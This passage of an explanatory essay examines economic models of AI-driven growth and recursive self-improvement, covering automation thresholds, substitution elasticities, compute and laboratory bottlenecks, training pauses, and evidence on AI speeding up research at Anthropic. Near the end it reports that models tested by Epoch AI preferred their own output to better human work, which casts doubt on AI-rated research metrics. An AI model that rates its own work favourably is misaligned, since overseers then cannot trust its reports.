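This is far below the explosion threshold, but it doesn't show that an economy could easily grow at the pace of Moore's Law, because the 7% result depends on human research effort growing extraordinarily fast. In the model, the number of people who work on AI software triples every year. If every human input instead grew by 1% a year, 1.50 would fall to 0.0753, 0.031 would fall to 0.0153, and the same automation share would support growth of only 3%.

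| Automation share | Output growth, human inputs at the model's rates | Output growth, all human inputs at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 7% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 86% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 254% | 14% |
| 12.77% | 668% | 34.7% |
| Above 13.3% | Explosive | Explosive |

With slow human inputs, the economy needs an automation share of about 12.8% to match Moore's Law, just below the threshold of 13.3%. At that share, each round of feedback is 96% as large as the one before, so even a small change could move growth far from this pace. Growth stays between 30% and 40% only if the automation share is between about 12.7% and 12.8%. If r for chip research were 4.5 instead of 5, growth would be 13%, and if r were 5.5, growth would explode.

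Growth on the faster path is much less sensitive to r for chips. At the same human growth rates as before, lowering r to 4.5 cuts output growth from 34.5% to 32%, and raising it to 5.5 increases growth to 38%. Most of the growth on this path comes from the rapid increase in researchers, so it doesn't depend on feedback that is almost strong enough to cause runaway growth.

Davidson and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that automating 8% of tasks would double the growth rate. This fits the slow path, where the equations above give about 7%. On the fast path, they give little more than 1%. With such a large difference, a figure like 7% means little without the growth rate of the human inputs.

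For the whole economy to grow as fast as Moore's Law, chips would also have to improve three to four times as fast as Moore's Law on either path. At an automation share of 7%, chip performance per dollar would have to grow by 138% a year in continuous terms, which means doubling every six months. On the slow path, it would have to double about every seven months. Over ten years on the fast path, it would increase almost a million-fold.

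### Can the number of researchers triple every year?

The 110% growth rate for software researchers is inferred from the pace of software progress. If software efficiency triples every year and r is 1, research effort must triple too, which is growth of 110% a year in continuous terms. Companies have not hired that fast. Ho and Whitfill's figures show that OpenAI's staff grew by 85% a year, also in continuous terms, between 2022 and 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reports that the company planned to grow to 8,000 people, partly to sell more AI products to businesses.

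By the same figures, OpenAI's total research effort did grow at about the rate used in the model. But most of that effort was computing power for experiments, which depends on chips and money that are already part of the feedback loops. Treating all of it as a human input that keeps growing on its own makes steady growth look easier to reach.

The tripling also couldn't last, because starting from 8,000 people, it would take about 12 years to employ every worker in the world. The economy wouldn't reach Moore's Law pace by then. In the simplified version of the model, a sudden jump to 7% automation immediately raises output growth to 14%, because AI labour is already growing fast. Growth then rises slowly because chip research and general research take decades to settle at their new rates. It would be about 21% when there were no more workers to hire, and would eventually fall to 3% with all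 human inputs growing by 1% a year.

Slower hiring means that AI has to do more of the work. These shares would all produce steady growth at Moore's Law pace:

| Growth of human inputs | Automation share needed |
|---|---|
| Software researchers triple every year | 7.0% |
| Software researchers double every year | 8.1% |
| Software researchers grow by 1% a year, others as in the model | 10.8% |
| All human inputs grow by 1% a year | 12.8% |

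The last row is the most realistic for a pace that has to last for decades. In the third row, the number of chip researchers still grows by about 7% a year, which the industry managed for a long time but can't manage forever. Steady growth at the pace of Moore's Law is therefore possible in the model, but the longer it has to last, the closer the economy has to be to explosive growth.

### Who pays for the machines?

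A constant saving rate, a convenient assumption when growth is 2 or 3%, implies a large change in the economy at 35%. With today's ratio of capital to output, an economy couldn't grow that fast even if it invested everything it produced. If it invested only a fifth of its output, as rich countries do today, and 7% of its capital wore out each year, its capital would be worth about half a year of output, instead of three years or more. The model permits this because other inputs can replace missing capital, but each unit of output would have to be made with about a sixth of the buildings and equipment used today.

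Spending on AI has recently grown much faster than the model's steady path allows. Davidson and colleagues note that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a continuous rate of about 119% a year. Better chips account for perhaps 40 percentage points of this, and buying more chips accounts for the remaining 79. If a country spent 1% of its output on AI chips and that share grew at a continuous rate of 79% a year, it would reach 100% in under six years. A rising share of spending can therefore make AI labour grow faster than in the model for a few years, but not indefinitely.

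A better model would let investors decide how much to spend. Epoch AI built GATE, its model of AI automation, to link the economics to how AI developers think about computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth surges more easily in GATE than expected, and that the model supports much larger investment in AI than today's. The broad conclusion that growth would surge therefore depends less on one fixed saving rate, though these results don't show that investors would put up the money.

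### Automation that happens all at once

In the simulations, AI takes over its share of the work in a single step. A real economy would more likely automate gradually, and its growth would lag behind the steady rate for its current automation share because chips and general technology respond slowly. By the time output was growing at Moore's Law pace, 35% a year, AI might already have passed the 13% threshold, in which case growth would keep rising beyond that pace.

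If the automation share rises by one percentage point a year and human inputs grow slowly, the share would spend only about two months in the 0.15-percentage-point range that supports steady growth of 30 to 40%. Automation would have to stop within that range to sustain such growth, and nothing in the model would make it stop there. A government might hold growth down on purpose, or some tasks might prove too hard for AI, but such a limit would be very unlikely to fall within so narrow a range.

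A sudden jump also depends on research being able to absorb many new researchers at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models wrongly assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Researchers can only work at the same time if someone can divide the problem into separate useful tasks and combine the results. The article still describes a technological explosion as probable. Its objection applies most strongly to the six-year simulation, in which AI takes over all software research at once.

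### A thousand times as much bookkeeping

The most generous assumption in Davidson and colleagues' model is that tasks combine with an elasticity of one, so more of one task can always make up for less of another. Under this assumption, if AI took over only bookkeeping and similar office work, which make up 7% of all labour, and then did a thousand times as much of it, the economy's effective labour would rise by 62%. On the fast path, AI labour grows quickly enough for this to happen every 28 months.

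A thousand times as much bookkeeping would probably be of little use to anyone. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same thousandfold increase would raise effective labour by only 7.5%, and even unlimited bookkeeping would add hardly anything more. Moll and Imas similarly argue that double-digit growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI can produce.

The 13% threshold therefore holds only as long as adding more AI labour remains useful. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks left to people could weaken the feedback as AI labour grows, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

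## What could hold automated research back?

AI could supply a thousand times as much code and analysis, but this would achieve little if people still had to choose the research questions and laboratories still had to test the answers. Similarly, a shop with 100 pairs of shoes that receives another 900 left shoes can still sell only 100 pairs.

### From shoes to a formula

Most inputs to research are less rigid than shoes. A team with plenty of analysts and few laboratory technicians can plan its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. The usual way to describe such intermediate cases is a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, ε (epsilon). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest,

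research effort = [f^(1/ε) × AI^(1 − 1/ε) + (1 − f)^(1/ε) × H^(1 − 1/ε)]^(ε/(ε − 1))

where AI is the amount of AI labour and H is the amount of human labour, both counted in researchers. The formula holds as long as there is enough AI labour that people don't have to help with AI's tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5 it becomes much simpler:

research effort = 1 ÷ (f² ÷ AI + (1 − f)² ÷ H)

The table shows what happens with 100 human researchers when AI does half of the tasks. Shoes are the case with an elasticity of zero.

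| AI labour | Effort, elasticity 0 | Effort, elasticity 0.5 | Effort, elasticity 1 | Gain from 1% more AI labour, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 364 | 632 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 396 | 2,000 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 400 | Unlimited | 0% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour can't raise effort above 400. People concentrate on the half of the tasks that AI can't do, which doubles their output on each one. The automated tasks no longer limit effort, which doubles the total again. Raising effort further would require more people or more automation.

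The last column matters most for recursive self-improvement. The explosion condition of Davidson and colleagues assumes that a 1% increase in AI labour always raises research effort by f%, which is true only at an elasticity of one. At an elasticity of 0.5, the rise in research effort from 1% more AI labour falls from 0.5% to 0.01% as AI labour grows a hundredfold, which weakens the feedback loops. An economy could therefore start above the threshold for explosive growth and fall below it a few years later, even if AI's share of tasks stays the same.

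### Automating what is left

Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The formula shows how quickly that is. With unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed

ceiling = H ÷ (1 − f)^(1/(1 − ε))

so the ceiling rises whenever the human share of tasks, 1 − f, shrinks. To keep research effort growing with a fixed number of people, the ceiling has to grow at least as fast as effort does:

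rate at which the human share shrinks ≥ (1 − ε) × growth of research effort

Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's research effort grew by about 115% a year between 2022 and 2025. If the elasticity is 0.5, sustaining that rate without hiring would require the share of tasks left to people to halve about every 14 months. If people started with half of the tasks, they would have 0.2% of them after ten years. For effort to grow at an increasing rate, their share would have to halve in less and less time.

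If some tasks can never be automated, the ceiling stops rising at some point. Its height depends on how large that permanent human share is and on the elasticity:

| Tasks that AI can never do | Highest effort, elasticity 0 | Highest effort, elasticity 0.5 | Highest effort, elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 25 times | 62 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times | 2,200 times |
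| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

These are multiples of what the same people could achieve without AI. A permanent human share rules out explosive growth but still allows a large surge. The effect of that surge depends on the returns to research, r. With r at 0.32 for the economy as a whole, a hundredfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology 4.4 times as good. If the economy still needed people as much as it does today, that gain could sustain growth at the pace of Moore's Law for about six years. Even the 10,000-fold increase could sustain it for only about 13 years.

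Tadepalli estimates whether automation is fast enough, at least for AI research. The standard equation treats all research labour as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it gets out of each chip. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. People become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, with no new AI researchers to share the work.

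Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizons that the testing organisation METR publishes. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. The spread of lengths among METR's 96 test tasks suggests that each doubling would automate about 60% of the work still left to people.

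Tadepalli then divides both kinds of progress by the growth of research effort. Acceleration requires both ratios to be above one. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both ratios exceed one in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs span a range of published estimates that are often poor. Efficiency is the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations, and its growth rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

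The capability estimate is probably too high. If every doubling of the time horizon removes 60% of the remaining human work, and the horizon doubles every 131 days, the human share of AI research falls by 92% a year, which would take it from half to 4% in one year. AI companies are still hiring quickly, which suggests that they need people for work that task length doesn't measure.

The efficiency estimate also leaves out the computing power that experiments use. Tadepalli counts only laboratory staff and finds that research effort grows 86% a year. Ho and Whitfill include computing power and put the growth at 115%. With their figure, the efficiency ratio would be 0.8 and progress would not sustain itself.

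### Genius in half of the job

A different way to look at the problem is to hold the research budget fixed and ask how much faster research would go if AI became extraordinarily good at part of it. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, does this for research in general. (The idea production function is the work of another economist, Charles Jones. Both are among the co-authors of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.)

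In the model, machines already do some research tasks, as microscopes and computers do today, and about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. The main examples use an elasticity of 0.5. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would speed up by a factor of

1 ÷ (2/3)² = 2.25

because the other two thirds of the cost would remain. But much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI can improve only half of it, the factor falls to 1.44.

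Progress speeds up far more if AI also takes over work from people:

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 60% | 14 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Technology would have to improve about fourteen times as fast as it does now for an economy like today's to grow at the pace of Moore's Law. In this model, AI would have to do at least 60% of what human researchers do to reach that rate, and 60% would be enough only if machines were infinitely productive at everything they do. If machines became ten times as productive as today's research machines, AI would have to take over about 90%. The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would not be enough if half of the work had to happen outside the datacenter.

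Some evidence supports the elasticity of 0.5. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Ahmadpoor and Jones found elasticities below one in every field, with a median of about 0.5. They compared teams of people, though, so the result may not apply to people working with AI. Jones also cites the effect of computers on economics. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, but understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

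The speed-ups in the table are immediate effects, assuming a fixed budget. They shrink as ideas get harder to find, and they don't include the effect of any extra money that faster progress might attract.

Jones is also a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyses about 207,000 research sessions and models how far AI could speed up different fields. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's current abilities and rises at most 15- to 16-fold if AI automates every non-physical step. These are scenarios, not forecasts. The upper figure would narrowly meet the fourteenfold requirement, but only in fields that need few physical steps. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

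### Can researchers make up for missing computers?

AI research requires experiments, which compete with other uses for scarce chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu examined whether more researchers can make up for too little computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations.

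The estimate is based on how companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper over this period while researchers' pay rose, and companies used far more computing per employee, as expected if the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means that when computing gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 2.6% more of it per employee.

But frontier models also grew much larger, and an experiment on a small model may not show what works in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, which counts the experiments a company can run at close to frontier scale. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. The second estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity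 of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't speed up research unless the number of experiments also grows, and vice versa.

If automation gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, its research effort would rise 330-fold at an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all at an elasticity of zero. This assumes that researchers and computing start with equal weight.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The staff numbers also include people who do no research. The first estimate depends on how computing prices are calculated. With a different method, it drops to 0.89, just below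 one, the dividing line between complements and substitutes. At 0.89, the thousandfold increase in researchers would raise effort only about 15-fold.

Better software wouldn't get around a shortage of frontier experiments, since it scales up the frontier model and the experiments by the same proportion. Better judgement might, because a researcher who can predict the result of a full-scale run from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful tests. If AI kept getting better at such predictions, a fixed stock of chips would limit research less and less. But evidence that some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale suggests that improving these predictions would be difficult.

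### Data and the speed of the physical world

AI systems also need data to learn from, and Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks. But they cite the argument that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that it gets more out of the same data. If that continues, a shortage of data need not hold AI back.

AI can get new data much more easily in some fields than in others. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, so an AI system can produce mathematics and learn from its mistakes without physical experiments. But to find out what a new protein does, someone has to make it and test it in a living system, as Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

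Intelligence can't always shorten the time that physical tests take. If a project needs a year of thinking followed by a year of laboratory work, AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the project's speed, because the laboratory work would still take a year. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Research could speed up fourteenfold only if unavoidable physical work made up at most 7% of the time it takes today. Laboratories can run many tests side by side, and AI could choose better ones, but a study of ageing in mice would still take as long as the mice take to age.

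A survey of scientists suggests that testing is already becoming the bottleneck. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 researchers in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would raise output by about a fifth if everything else kept up.

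The rest of the research process did not keep up. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

These are scientists' own impressions, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, because the same number of experiments can be worth more if AI helps scientists choose the most promising hypotheses. But the survey fits the formula's prediction that extra ideas lose value as they pile up.

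How scientists use AI supports the same conclusion. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In Gamble's interview *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says the work AI still does poorly continues to limit discovery.

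Robots could do more of the laboratory work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Building more of them would take investment, so this constraint would ease only as fast as the economy could produce the equipment.

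### Chips, electricity and money

The supply of computing itself depends on inputs that can't easily replace each other. A data centre needs chips, a site and a connection to the power grid, and chips are useless without electricity. A shortage of any one input can delay the whole project, and so can residents who persuade local officials to refuse permission. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company can't fix a shortage of computing quickly even if it has the money.

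Money may also run short, because spending on AI chips has been more than doubling every year. Investors can finance this for a while if they expect future profits, but eventually AI has to earn enough to pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on computing.

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give an idea of what would happen if spending stopped growing. Computing makes up about two thirds of research effort. If it grew only as fast as chips improve, and staff numbers kept growing as before,

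growth of effort = 0.67 × 40% + 0.33 × 85% = 55%

instead of 115%. With r at 0.95, algorithmic efficiency would eventually double every 16 months instead of every seven or eight. If hiring stopped as well, it would double only every 2.7 years, slower than Moore's Law. AI researchers could make up for the missing staff, but whether they could make up for the missing chips depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu couldn't pin down.

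### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies can also choose to hold research back, as some did in late 2026 when they decided to slow their training. The effect depends on whether a delay happens once or with every generation of AI.

A single two-month pause delays later progress by at most two months, and by less if smaller experiments continue during it. The pause doesn't change the returns to research or the strength of the feedback, so a process that would have accelerated without the pause would still accelerate.

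A required wait before each new generation, by contrast, lengthens the generation time that Ord describes. Suppose each generation improves on the last by 41%. If generations take a year, AI improves at the pace of Moore's Law, and adding a three-month wait lowers its continuous growth rate from 35% to 28%. If generations take only three months, the same wait halves the growth rate, from 139% to 69%. Waiting periods therefore have the largest effect when progress is fastest. They also prevent the generation time from shrinking towards zero, which rules out infinite progress in finite time.

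Pausing works only if all the main developers do it. If one company pauses alone, its competitors carry on, and it can learn from their advances once it resumes. The field then loses only what that company would have contributed.

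## Is AI already speeding up its own development enough?

Bottlenecks, diminishing returns and delays all affect one quantity, which is how much an improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues turned this into a test that researchers could check against data from AI companies. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

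The three terms correspond to the three steps of the loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and more research effort makes algorithms more efficient still. If a 1% gain in efficiency leads through these steps to a further gain of more than 1%, the loop sustains itself.

### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the first term, r, to 1. They set the third to 6.5, based on how scores rise with the computation used to train a model. At that value, a doubling of computation adds 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of efficiency does the same. The second term must then be at least

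1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 15% more research effort per point

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a time when it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is

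ln 4 ÷ 16 = 8.7% per point

or about 9% when compounded. The product of the three terms is 1 × 0.0866 × 6.5 = 0.56. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. Feedback of this strength more than doubles the effect of any outside push, but it dies out. To pass the test, research effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold over the same 16 points.

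Even 9% is probably too high. Staff reported the fourfold gain for their own work, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour's share is a third, as Ho and Whitfill's cost figures for OpenAI imply, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only 59%. That is 2.9% per point, which lowers the product to 0.19. Staff also gave the fourfold estimate for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the comparison is slightly mismatched.

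### Which number could change the answer?

The returns to research could. If effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the result depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one believes:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra effort needed per point | Product, with effort rising 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.63 | 24% | 0.36 |
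| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% | 1.2 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's best guess, under which AI research would already be accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues use the 3-fold estimate, which dates from 2024.

The index alone can't show which is right. With a slope of 6.5, scores should rise by 17 points a year if training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. They should rise by 15 points a year if training computation has stopped growing and efficiency rises 10-fold a year. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which is close to both, but only the second case passes the test. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how much computation companies have used to train their models since 2024, which Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish.

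The value of 6.5 relies on better algorithms and more computation being interchangeable. If some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, they aren't interchangeable, and the slope measures only the effect of computation.

The middle term is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it, but they offer a second way to estimate it, from company spending. The term equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by how much a point of capability is worth compared with running more AI. By older estimates, one point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more AI labour. At 30%, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 15%, even the whole budget would fall just short.

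No company publishes the share of its computing that goes to AI agents. At OpenAI, the share used for AI coding grew 100-fold within six months, but its size is unknown. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and if it started at 0.1%, it had reached 10% by July 2026. A company that moves computing to AI agents this quickly presumably thinks they are worth it.

The gain per point has probably risen as well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which couldn't do useful research work. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the recent gain. For example, if effort doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

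### Forty-five times the code

The amount of code AI writes is the easiest thing to measure. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure for the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

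Favaro and Clark write that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The later figure makes this clearer, because nobody has suggested that Anthropic's research became more than five times as fast from one quarter to the next.

Still, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies that researchers at Anthropic get more than twice as much done. In the simplest case, coding makes up a third of research work and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work is one. Eight times the code then exactly doubles output, and 45 times the code raises it about 3.6-fold. Kwa's calculation assumes that each line is as useful as it was before 2025, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

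Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. An automated reviewer does some of the reviewing. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

### Time saved

Time saved is a closer measure of what matters, but people are bad at judging it. In a 2025 randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks on software they knew well and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them faster.

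This result is now badly out of date, and repeating the trial has proved difficult. METR (2026) offered developers $50 an hour for a follow-up, but more of them refused than before because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The follow-up therefore missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Its raw estimates were a speed-up of 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are very uncertain and probably too low.

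Estimates of the speedup can also be too high because of which tasks people give AI. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven technical staff working with Claude Code and found that they did the tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. But people give AI the tasks it does well, as well as work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on this, so the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

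METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how AI had changed the value of their work. Compared with working without AI, they estimated that value at 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times as much by March 2027. According to the investment site Angels Den, the 349 respondents were about 2% of the people METR had emailed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

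Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have done anyway. That restriction excludes work like the 800 fixes, which makes the estimates more useful, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results were weak evidence.

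### Can AI do the research itself?

Tests of research ability avoid the problem of self-reports, but they vary in how closely they resemble research. The most impressive results are on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These gains depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

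In a harder test, Anthropic let Claude agents choose their own experiments on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The poor transfer matters more than the 97%, because methods that work only at small scale are a common failure in AI research.

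Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher did. It judged the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. For 127 other moments, in which the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

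Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The metric comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people still supervised the work.

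If people's share of the work fell from 99% to 74% in six months, it was halving about every 14 months. That is just fast enough to keep OpenAI's research effort growing at its recent rate without new staff, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. But at that elasticity, taking over 26% of the tasks can speed up research labour by at most 1.8 times, however fast AI works. The true effect could be smaller, because AI that leads a piece of work under supervision doesn't necessarily do all of it.

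In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models recycled existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's ratings, because Claude produced them.

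The same test raises a problem for the 15% threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. If models with nearly the same index score differ this much in useful research work, a one-point gain on the index has no fixed value to a research team.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct test is whether AI itself is improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside attempt to measure this. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

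METR's estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the earlier rate.

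Anthropic said in an August document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Outsiders can't check much of this because, METR says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

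Another plausible explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that change. Anthropic's scores show one similar change, about a year later. This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for the whole field. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is the main cause of the *current* speed, but the reasons for that judgement are redacted.

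A large new model could also explain part of the speedup. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. If AI's help is the cause, progress should speed up again as models improve, and it should do so at OpenAI too. If the cause is reasoning training or a larger model, growth should settle at its new rate.

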